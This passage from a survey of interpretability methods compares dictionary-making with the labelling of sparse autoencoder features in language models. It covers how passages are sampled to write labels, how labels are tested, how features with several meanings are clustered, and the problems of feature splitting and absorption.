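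The choice of passages can matter far more for an individual feature than it does for the medians. Paulo and colleagues give one example where peak passages produced the worse label and another where they produced the better one.

| Feature | Passages shown | Label, in short | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Peak | a buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
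| Buffers | Whole range | separation in space or time; also *buff*, *buffs* and *Buffy* | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Peak | food and events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Like the invented *truce* feature in the previous section, the buffer feature responds partly to a concept and partly to a string of letters, and the peak examples showed only the concept. A lexicographer would find *Buffy* in a random sample of lines and have to decide how to treat it.

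The wider sample of typical examples was representative of the food feature, but the explainer apparently could not find what the examples had in common. Its label instead described grammar that occurs in almost any English sentence, and was little better than guessing.

### How many passages to show

A random sample has to be large enough to include the less common uses. If a sense makes up 5% of a word's uses, the chance that a random sample of n lines misses it is 0.95ⁿ. One example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, so the last column of the table gives the chance of drawing at least three.

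| Lines in the sample | Chance of missing the sense | Chance of at least three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 20 | 36% | 8% |
| 40 | 13% | 32% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 99.8% |

The same figures apply to a feature that responds to something other than its main concept in 5% of its active passages. A random sample of 40 passages, the number Paulo and colleagues show the explainer, will usually include at least one of these but will include three or more only about a third of the time. An explainer given one odd passage among 40, and told it may ignore uninformative ones, will probably ignore it. Lexicographers using Corpus Pattern Analysis take samples of 200 or more lines, so they are unlikely to miss a secondary use this common.

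Sampling from quantiles helps if the rare use is concentrated at one level of activation. Suppose the rare use occurs only in the weakest tenth of the passages and makes up half of that tenth. A sample of four passages from each tenth would miss it 6% of the time (0.5⁴), compared with 13% for 40 passages drawn at random. A sample of peaks would always miss it, however large the sample.

Researchers now choose passages in several ways. *Circuit Insights* (2025) divides the activation range into 20 quantile bins and gives extra weight to rare, strong activations, because most activations are close to zero and a plain random sample would contain few strong ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses mixed samples as another compromise, with peaks making up a third of each full sample.

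In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) also show the explainer inactive documents. They label features of a system that detects AI-written text, using ten documents per feature, grouped by activation level. To test a label, they give the scorer 50 documents and ask which level each came from. This checks whether the label predicts weak activations as well as strong ones. In their stricter setting, they keep only features whose predicted and actual levels have a correlation above 0.7. But ten documents can easily miss a rare use. Even if all ten were drawn at random from the feature's active documents, there would be about a 60% chance of missing a use found in 5% of those documents.

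Labelling from peak examples is still common. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the explainer describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and the scorer then has to pick the five active texts out of a set of ten. The other five are random, so most of them are probably easy to rule out.

### Testing labels on new text

All of these methods start with passages on which the feature is active. To find out whether a label is too broad, researchers have to collect text that fits the label and check whether the feature is active on it.

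*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's labels of neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. The researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8, which were among OpenAI's best. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the label.

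On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 labels, a higher OpenAI score did not go with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

The original scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

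These were neurons, and OpenAI had reported that most of its labels were poor. But Anthropic found a similar problem with SAE features it had presented as good examples. For *Circuits Updates* (2024), its researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of 160,000 text snippets was to the labels of the four features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They kept the snippets rated at least 9 out of 10 and checked whether the features were active on them. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely for them to test its feature.

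The other three features were inactive on most of the snippets that fitted their labels. The brain science feature was inactive throughout a passage on how nerve fibres regrow in the central nervous system, and the tourist attraction feature was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat. Other features were often active where these were not. One tended to be active near the word "brain", often where the brain science feature was inactive. These results, which Anthropic asked readers to treat as preliminary, suggest that the labels were too broad, since each feature seemed to respond to only part of the topic in its label.

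However, an inactive feature does not always mean a bad label. The feature itself may respond so erratically that no label could predict it well. To separate the two problems, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) left labels out of their test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, ten of them peak examples, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

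The experiment covered 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million. Most did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored 0.9 or higher on a standard automated test, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. The judges saw no difference in kind between 79% of the failed texts and the real examples, and they reached the same verdict for 83% of genuine active passages.

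Low sensitivity may be more common than Tian and colleagues found, because they left out rare features and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. This removed 79% of the features they sampled and probably favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

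In an early trial, adding the feature's label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some labels were too general. The examples contained information that the labels left out.

Concordances have a related limitation. The lines for *settle* show every use of the word in the corpus, but not how often people describe the end of a dispute with some other word. A lexicographer can define *settle* without knowing that, but someone who wants to use a feature to detect a concept needs to know how often the concept occurs without the feature being active.

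### How much weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues concentrate on strong activations for two reasons. They expect very weak activations to mean little, because they found that setting small activations to zero can make a feature fit its label better without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They also note that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

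A reply to the critical *Comments* agrees that activation strength matters, but says that removing small activations still harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. It suggests measuring a label by the share of the feature's total activation it covers rather than by a count of passages, an option already mentioned for feature 20,417.

Suppose that, for the invented feature with 300 peaks, every peak has an activation of 8 and every weaker passage an activation of 1. The label fits 42% of the passages but covers 52% of the total activation (6,280 out of 12,100). Another reasonable measure is the square of the activation, because when a feature is deleted, the squared change in the rebuilt internal state grows with the square of the feature's activation. By that measure the label covers 80%. So the case for peaks could be fairly strong for this feature, but it depends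 on how much stronger the peaks are and on which measure is right. The peaks would have to be about 160 times as strong as the rest for the label to cover 90% of the total activation.

Stronger activation does not always make a passage more informative. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible. For 30% of features, the generated text activated the feature more strongly than any passage they found in the corpus. Yet an explainer wrote worse labels from the generated text than from corpus passages. The generated texts were also less varied, which may explain the worse labels.

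The food feature is better evidence for using peak examples, because its pattern was obvious in them but hard to see in the wider sample. One remedy is to have the explainer write a label from each kind of sample, then keep the one that better predicts the feature's activations across their whole range. We would then have kept the peak-example label for food and the broader label for buffers.

Whether a label from peak examples is good enough also depends on how people use it. The label was good enough for Anthropic's experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, in which Claude began to identify itself as the bridge when the feature was set to ten times its maximum activation. The critic's counterexample is an alarm that shuts an AI system down whenever a "code error" feature is too active. With a low threshold, the alarm would go off for many things that are not code errors, and with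 a high one it would miss real errors that activate the feature weakly.

The critic suggests ignoring activations below about half the maximum when interpreting features. This would make many peak labels more accurate, as long as the label states the cut-off and people apply it when they use the feature. Otherwise, the label should describe the weaker activations too. An entry for the Golden Gate feature might read: "At high activation, the Golden Gate Bridge; at lower activation, also other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and much unrelated text."

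## Clustering studies: features with more than one meaning

A single short label describes a feature poorly if the feature responds to unrelated things, as the buffer feature responds to both barriers and *Buffy*. Several research teams now sort the evidence into groups and label each group, a step that most pipelines leave out. This helps only if the evidence falls into distinct groups, and the uses of many words do not.

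### Ambiguous words and vague words

*Bank* is ambiguous because it can mean a place to keep money or a slope, and a listener has to pick the right meaning. *Bike* keeps the same meaning in Kilgarriff's examples of oiling a bike, drying one off and riding one that goes like the wind, although they bring to mind its moving parts, its surfaces and its speed. Linguists call such a word vague, or general, because it leaves details for the context to fill in.

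The sentence about Mary, Agnes and the pike is an example of the crossed-readings test, which linguists use to tell ambiguity from vagueness. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so *hand* is vague between left and right.

*Pike* and *hand* are easy cases. In harder cases, there may be no sentence in which both uses have the same grammar, as the test requires. "Mary ate, and John, the apple" is bad English whatever *eat* means, so it cannot show whether *eat* has different senses with and without an object. A sentence can also sound odd for reasons other than ambiguity. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" is odd, but if that proved *newspaper* ambiguous between a copy and a company, the dictionary would need more and more entries for the other things the word can refer to. With enough ingenuity, an investigator can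 also often invent a context that makes a crossed reading acceptable.

Kilgarriff therefore distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness by how a word's uses cluster. A word is ambiguous if its uses fall into two entirely distinct clusters, but "vague" may describe it better if the clusters are less distinct. He sees no reason to expect a sharp line between the two.

Even distinct meanings may not be independent. Kilgarriff describes a 1992 experiment by Williams on adjectives such as *firm*, which can mean "solid" or "strict". *Firm* helped people recognise the word *solid* even when the context called for "strict", but it did not help them recognise *strict* when the context called for "solid".

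### How well a word's uses cluster

*Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability* (McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk, 2016) places words on a scale from *crane*, which means either a bird or a lifting device, to *thing*, whose meaning comes entirely from context. *Paint* is in between, since painting a picture, a room and a mural on a house are related activities. The OntoNotes project kept regrouping example sentences so that annotators could reliably tell a word's senses apart, but for some words it never succeeded.

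*Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2009) describes two experiments in which annotators gave graded answers. In one, they scored how well each of a word's senses in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, applied to the word in context, instead of choosing the best one. In the other, they read two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar the two uses were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). According to *graded sense and usage annotation*, the project's page about the data, the answers correlated with older annotations but weakened the case for clear-cut boundaries between senses. Some words got mostly 1s and 5s, while others got many ratings in between.

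Broader senses do not always solve the problem. *Measuring Word Meaning in Context* (2013), by the same researchers, reports that for some words, as one would expect, annotators tended to rate two uses in the same broad sense as more alike than two uses in different ones. For other words, they tended to rate uses in different broad senses as more alike.

McCarthy and colleagues then tried to predict which words would be easy to divide. They used 45 words, each in ten sentences. For each sentence, other people had already suggested English substitutes and Spanish translations for the word. For *post*, these included "pole" and *poste* in a sentence about a fence, and "position" and *puesto* in one about a job.

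Some of their measures are based on k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, k. It tries to minimise

Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

where x is the position of one use and c(x) is the centre of its cluster. The measures check how tight the clusters are, how far apart they are, and how much this total changes with k. For a word like *crane*, going from one cluster to two should reduce the total sharply. A different measure sorts the sentences once by their English substitutes and once by their Spanish translations, then checks whether the groups match.

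McCarthy and colleagues found that more clusterable words tended to get fewer middling ratings and more agreement between annotators, even after controlling for how many meanings each word had. The k-means measures were the most promising. However, the study covered a small set of words, and people supplied the substitutes, which made the data unusually clean. Passages that activate a feature are likely to be messier.

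### Testing SAEs on words with several meanings

If an SAE had a separate feature for each meaning of *bank*, nobody would need to sort that word's meanings afterwards. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs separate meanings this way, using 1,112 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, *space* counts as having different meanings when it refers to outer space and to a gap between someone's teeth, but the same meaning when it refers to that gap and to an open area in the jungle.

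They ran the sentences through GPT-2 Small and noted which SAE feature was most active on the shared word in each. Ideally, two sentences would have the same top feature if and only if the word had the same meaning in both.

Larger SAEs did better, but the gains eventually levelled off. In deeper layers, different meanings more often had different top features. The same happened more often in SAEs trained on the output of attention than in SAEs trained on other parts of the same layer. This makes sense, since attention is the part of the model that carries information from one token to another, and only the context can show which meaning of *space* a sentence uses.

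Two newer types of SAE, designed to reconstruct the model's state more accurately with few active features, did worse than the plain ReLU type. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not guarantee features with single meanings.

That comparison relies on F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning. An SAE with one top feature for every use of *space*, whatever its meaning, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Labelling pairs "same" or "different" by coin toss would give an F1 of only 0.5. A lower F1 therefore need not mean that an SAE separates meanings less well. The result for deeper layers has the opposite weakness, because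 an SAE with a new top feature for every sentence would separate all pairs, including those with the same meaning.

The test also uses only the strongest feature, which might respond to the word *space* in general while weaker features distinguish its meanings.

### Sorting passages by topic

Features can also combine things that have no word in common. PRISM, the method in Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, looks for these combinations in four steps:

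1. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spread across that range. An excerpt's activation is the average over its 512 tokens.
2. A second model turns each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
3. k-means sorts the embeddings into five clusters.
4. The explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 most active excerpts in each cluster and writes a label.

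To test a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The AUC then measures how well the feature's activation separates these from 1,000 random texts. Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 neurons or features from each of four sources. They compared PRISM's labels with OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and with Output-Centric's for the other three sources. Output-Centric is a method that also uses a feature's effect on the model's output.

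| Source | Earlier method, one label | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column overstates PRISM's advantage because it counts the best of five labels for PRISM but only one label for the earlier method. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's real labels. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so its labels clearly capture something about these neurons.

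The results for SAE features were poor. The best of five labels was no better than a single label from the earlier method, and the average label was about as good as guessing or worse. This may be partly because activations were averaged over 512 tokens. An SAE feature is often active on only a few tokens, so the average might barely change even when the label is correct.

PRISM also estimates how many meanings a feature has by measuring how similar its five labels are, with low scores indicating several meanings. Seven people rated the similarity of the labels for eight features, and their ratings broadly matched PRISM's. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, a person's score was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38.

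### Sorting the explainer's guesses

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters pieces of explanations instead of passages. GPT-4o reads a neuron's peak examples and writes long explanations that include every plausible pattern. It then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the # symbol appears in a comment". The HDBSCAN algorithm groups similar conditions, and the most central one in each group becomes a label. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

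GPT-4o then revises each label up to five times. Each time it writes eight candidates, and the system keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on passages held back for testing.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and two to three in the others. Revising the labels improved the correlation between predicted and real activations in every layer, usually by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. But the baseline was the same system without revision, so the experiment shows that revising labels helps but doesn't show that several labels are better than one.

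In some of the published examples, the number of meanings also looks too high. One neuron has three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these look like one meaning described at three levels of generality.

Another neuron has six final labels, and at least three of them concern # symbols or comments in code. One of these also mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets, which appear to be the marks the system puts around active tokens. An early hypothesis about words such as "Calculate" is missing from the final list. Sorting the explainer's guesses can therefore keep its mistakes and drop a pattern that may have been real.

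### Sorting passages by cause

CircuitLens, one of the two methods in *Circuit Insights*, groups passages by what made the feature active. It works on transcoders, which make it fairly easy to calculate how much an earlier feature j contributed to a later feature i. In its simplest form, the contribution is

fⱼ (dⱼ · eᵢ)

where fⱼ is the earlier feature's activation, dⱼ is the direction it adds to the model's internal state, and eᵢ is the direction that activates the later feature. A fuller version allows for what the model does between the two layers. CircuitLens also calculates which earlier tokens contributed through attention.

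For each of 100 passages, it lists the main contributors and drops those that appear in too few passages. It then compares every pair of lists by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either. If one passage has five contributors, another has four, and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. It groups the passages with a clustering algorithm that is similar to NeuronScope's and can leave some passages out as outliers.

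CircuitLens hides most of the words in a passage that did not contribute before showing it to the explainer. The explainer labels each group, then merges the labels into one sentence of under 30 words. The merged sentence is easier to use, but readers can no longer tell how many groups there were or how common each was.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B. The baseline was Puri and colleagues' method, which labels a feature from its peak examples. In the table, clarity measures how much more strongly a feature responds to texts written to fit its label than to ordinary text. The scores are averages over ten layers, calculated from the published results.

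| Method | Source of passages | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | peaks from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens | peaks from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | whole range, from 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.45 |

With the same data, CircuitLens produced much clearer labels but hardly changed purity, which should rise when a label covers more of a feature's meanings. The gain in clarity may therefore come mainly from hiding irrelevant words, although the experiment did not test hiding and clustering separately. The last row changes both the sampling method and the amount of text, so it is unclear which lowered the scores.

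### When the groups are not meanings

A method with a fixed number of clusters produces that many labels, however many meanings the feature has. PRISM produced five labels for one Gemma feature, and all five were about time. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number may also miss some of a feature's main concepts. Increasing the number of clusters improved the best label but made the average label worse, because it split coherent patterns between clusters.

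Kopf and colleagues' similarity score partly solves this problem. The time feature's labels were very similar, which showed that it had one meaning. But low similarity can mean that a feature has many meanings or none. The labels for Llama's neurons were often nearly as dissimilar as labels picked at random, and the average label scored 0.52. The researchers take the dissimilarity as a sign of diverse meanings, but labels that fit nothing would be about as dissimilar.

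CircuitLens can find one group for a feature, or none. It found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. In layer 12, an unusually large share of features had only outliers. The explainer may also output that it found no concept.

Someone still has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as one group. At the usual setting, CircuitLens split a feature for colours into white clothes and green or black containers, and left out a grey mouse and some white flowers. A looser setting put all of these examples in one group, which *Circuit Insights* considers the clearer interpretation. How finely to divide a feature depends partly on what the labels are for, but here the finer groups clearly shared a meaning.

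Sorting by topic can also hide what the passages share. If k-means sorted the passages for feature 20,417, the invented "end of a dispute" feature, into five clusters, they might well be strikes, lawsuits, wars, family quarrels and sport, even though the meaning is the same in all five. The nine passages where *truce* was a name, a misprint or a word under discussion would probably be scattered, since a passage about a racehorse and one about a rhyme have no topic in common. Sorting by cause would be more likely to group them, because an earlier feature for the word *truce* could contribute to all nine.

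This problem may have affected PRISM's labels for a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having one meaning. The labels include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Kopf and colleagues count these as distinct concepts, but "a" and "three" both come before nouns and have similar grammatical functions, so at least two of the labels may describe one pattern.

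*Circuit Insights* describes a clearer case, a feature in layer 12. Grouping its passages by cause split them into groups that each had a loose theme but no obvious connection to each other. The connection appeared only when CircuitLens hid the words that did not contribute. The feature was active on things that the text had already mentioned or had marked with words like "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

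McCarthy and colleagues' comparison of English substitutes with Spanish translations suggests a check that none of these methods includes, which is sorting the same passages once by topic and once by what causes the feature to activate. If the groups match, they are more likely to be separate meanings. If passages on five topics have the same cause, one label is probably enough. A researcher can then change the suspected cause while keeping the topic the same, for example by replacing "the committee" with "a committee" in a passage that activates the layer 12 feature. If the feature stops activating, its label should mention the grammar.

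## Comparisons of inventories: how finely to divide meanings and features

### One word in several dictionaries

Hanks notes that a lexicographer could give the verb *abate* a single sense, "become less intense", or could separate storms that abate from political protests that abate, because the two have different implications. He counts choosing the right level of generality among the hardest decisions in lexicography.

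Lexicographers "lump" two slightly different patterns of use when they treat them as one meaning, and "split" them when they treat them as two. According to Kilgarriff, lexicographers make these choices every day and know they are subjective, and the opposite choice would often have been just as good.

Dictionaries therefore differ even on simple words. The second edition of the COBUILD dictionary gives *knife* one sense for the weapon and another for the cutlery. The third edition of Longman's has one sense covering anything with a blade. Longman's definition is accurate, but a diner who has a penknife and no cutlery can still reasonably say "I haven't got a knife".

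*Culture* is harder to divide into senses, and Penelope Stock, who worked on COBUILD, found that dictionaries did it in different ways. She thought people found the word useful because they could leave its meaning open. A list of senses cannot show that some blend into each other while others stay distinct. Charles Fillmore and Sue Atkins had similar complaints about dictionaries after studying *risk* and related words. They wanted to describe such words by frames, which are typical situations with their participants. The frame for *risk* includes a person, something the person values and a possible harm. "Risk your life" mentions the valued thing and "risk death" mentions the harm, but both describe the same kind of situation.

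If senses exist only relative to a purpose, as Kilgarriff argues, none of these dictionaries has to be wrong. A police force counting stabbings and a shop counting its stock would divide *knife* differently. *Pike* is an extreme case, because almost anyone reading a sentence about a pike has a reason to care whether it is a fish or a weapon.

### WordNet and OntoNotes

WordNet, the electronic dictionary whose senses annotators rated in the experiments described earlier, divides meanings finely. Version 3.0 lists ten senses of the noun *bank*, including one for the financial institution and another for its building. Such fine senses do little harm when someone looks up a word, but they caused problems when researchers used them to label running text so that programs could learn to choose the right sense in context. "She works at the bank" fits both the institution and the building, so annotators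 who have to pick one will sometimes disagree. Having more senses also leaves fewer examples of each to learn from. A hundred sentences containing *bank* provide only ten per sense on average, and far fewer for the rare senses.

The OntoNotes project produced a coarser inventory, largely by merging WordNet's senses. A linguist drafted the groups for a word, and two annotators used them to label about 50 sentences. If they agreed on less than 90% of the sentences, the linguist revised the groups and the annotators tried again. This rule is sensible for training data, though a translator might need some of the distinctions it removes.

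### Feature splitting

The level of detail depends on both the number of features researchers choose when they train the SAE and how broad a label the explainer then writes for each one.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small model and compared their features for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several features where a smaller one has a single feature.

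Of the three base64 features, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. The top strings for the other two contained no such text. The label "base64" would have been correct for all three, but readers would not have learned from it that the model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data.

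Finer features can also have different effects. In the smallest SAE, one feature was active on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest of the three SAEs had a version for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". However, some features in the larger SAEs combined parts of several features from a smaller one, so not every feature was a narrower version of a single coarser one.

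### Absorption

A dictionary with an entry for *spaniel* still defines *dog* so that it includes spaniels. But when an SAE has a feature for something specific, the general feature may not activate on it.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) studied this with a spelling task, in which a language model completes lines such as "dog has the first letter:". They found a feature for words starting with S in an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The feature identified these words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

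They then checked whether the "short" feature was serving the general feature's function. They used a simple classifier to find the direction in the model's internal state that indicates an initial S. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much in this direction as the general feature did, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's tendency to answer "S". This effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the S direction.

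Absorption happens because training penalises activation, by λ per unit. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose both have length 1, they are at right angles, and the model's internal state is s + w. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along s + w would need an activation of √2, the length of s + w, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options rebuild the state perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

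Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned a version of the more general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had trained, and found more of it in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token.

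Absorption lowers the precision of a label. For example, the label "words starting with S" covers "short", but the feature is inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption partly explains why Anthropic found features inactive on so much text that fitted their labels.

Chanin and colleagues are less worried by ordinary splitting. Another SAE had one feature for words starting with a lowercase l and one for words starting with a capital L. Both features were easy to identify, and the researchers think either the pair or a single "starts with L" feature could be more useful, depending on the context.

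### Whether SAEs find canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find a definitive list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. It uses eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, because the smaller SAE had lacked that information. Other additions made it worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one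 that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE therefore misses some things altogether, just as a pocket dictionary omits some words as well as merging senses.

Researchers tested whether features could be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The second SAE described each of 49,152 features as a mixture of about four components, chosen from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with E. The components of the rugby feature included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

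The components accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, which leaves much of "Einstein" unexplained. Absorption could also explain the initial-letter components, since an Einstein feature that has absorbed "starts with E" would contain a little of that direction. The breakdown may therefore reflect how SAEs are trained as much as how the model represents Einstein.

The list of features is not unique either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of the two SAEs to be as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same partner. For Pythia 160M, a small model, the SAEs had about 32,000 features each and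 shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had 131,000 features each and shared 30%. When nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Two SAEs can thus resemble two dictionaries that divide *culture* into different senses, with each entry making sense on its own. A high score for a label is not evidence that another SAE would contain the same feature.

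*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on more text raised the share of features with a close match in the larger run from 2% at five million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run at five million tokens, and label scores did not consistently improve with more data, so neither measure would have shown how much the features were still changing. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that the features that vary between runs carry little information individually, and that as groups they cover much the same regions of the model's internal space each time. If so, the runs differ in how they divide those regions into features.

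### Keeping several levels at once

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to stop specific features from damaging general ones. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. Theirs for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features, and training minimised

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the state rebuilt from the first m features only, and m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the state as well as they can without help from the rest, so they tend to be general. A later, more specific feature cannot take over part of a general feature's job without making the smaller reconstructions worse.

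In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for Lily and Sue and still had a general one that covered both.

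The table compares the Gemma SAE with an ordinary one, at an average of 40 active features per token.

| | Ordinary SAE (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the internal state explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. One type had roughly ten times as much absorption as the other, but their automated label scores were about the same, so the usual scores evidently do not detect absorption.

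Researchers test features on the first letters of words because anyone can check the right answer, but the test is narrow. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later attempt to learn features in a hierarchy, still uses first letters to measure splitting and absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a version of the absorption test for families of concepts, which are closer to what most labels describe.

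### Three labels for one feature

Even with a perfect SAE, the explainer would have to decide how broad to make each label. Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 10,000 new passages. Of these, 90 are sentencing remarks, in which a judge explains a criminal sentence, 80 are about other parts of criminal law, 20 are about other kinds of law, and 10 have nothing to do with law.

| Label | Passages that fit the label | Of these, feature active | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced test |
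|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 800 | 190 | 24% | 95% | 0.38 | 94% |
| Criminal law | 250 | 170 | 68% | 85% | 0.76 | 92% |
| Sentencing remarks | 100 | 90 | 90% | 45% | 0.60 | 72% |

"Criminal law" has the best F1. The last column gives the expected share of correct answers on a test with equal numbers of active passages and random inactive ones. "Law" scores highest on this test because few random passages are close misses. A researcher who chose labels by this test would end up with many vague ones.

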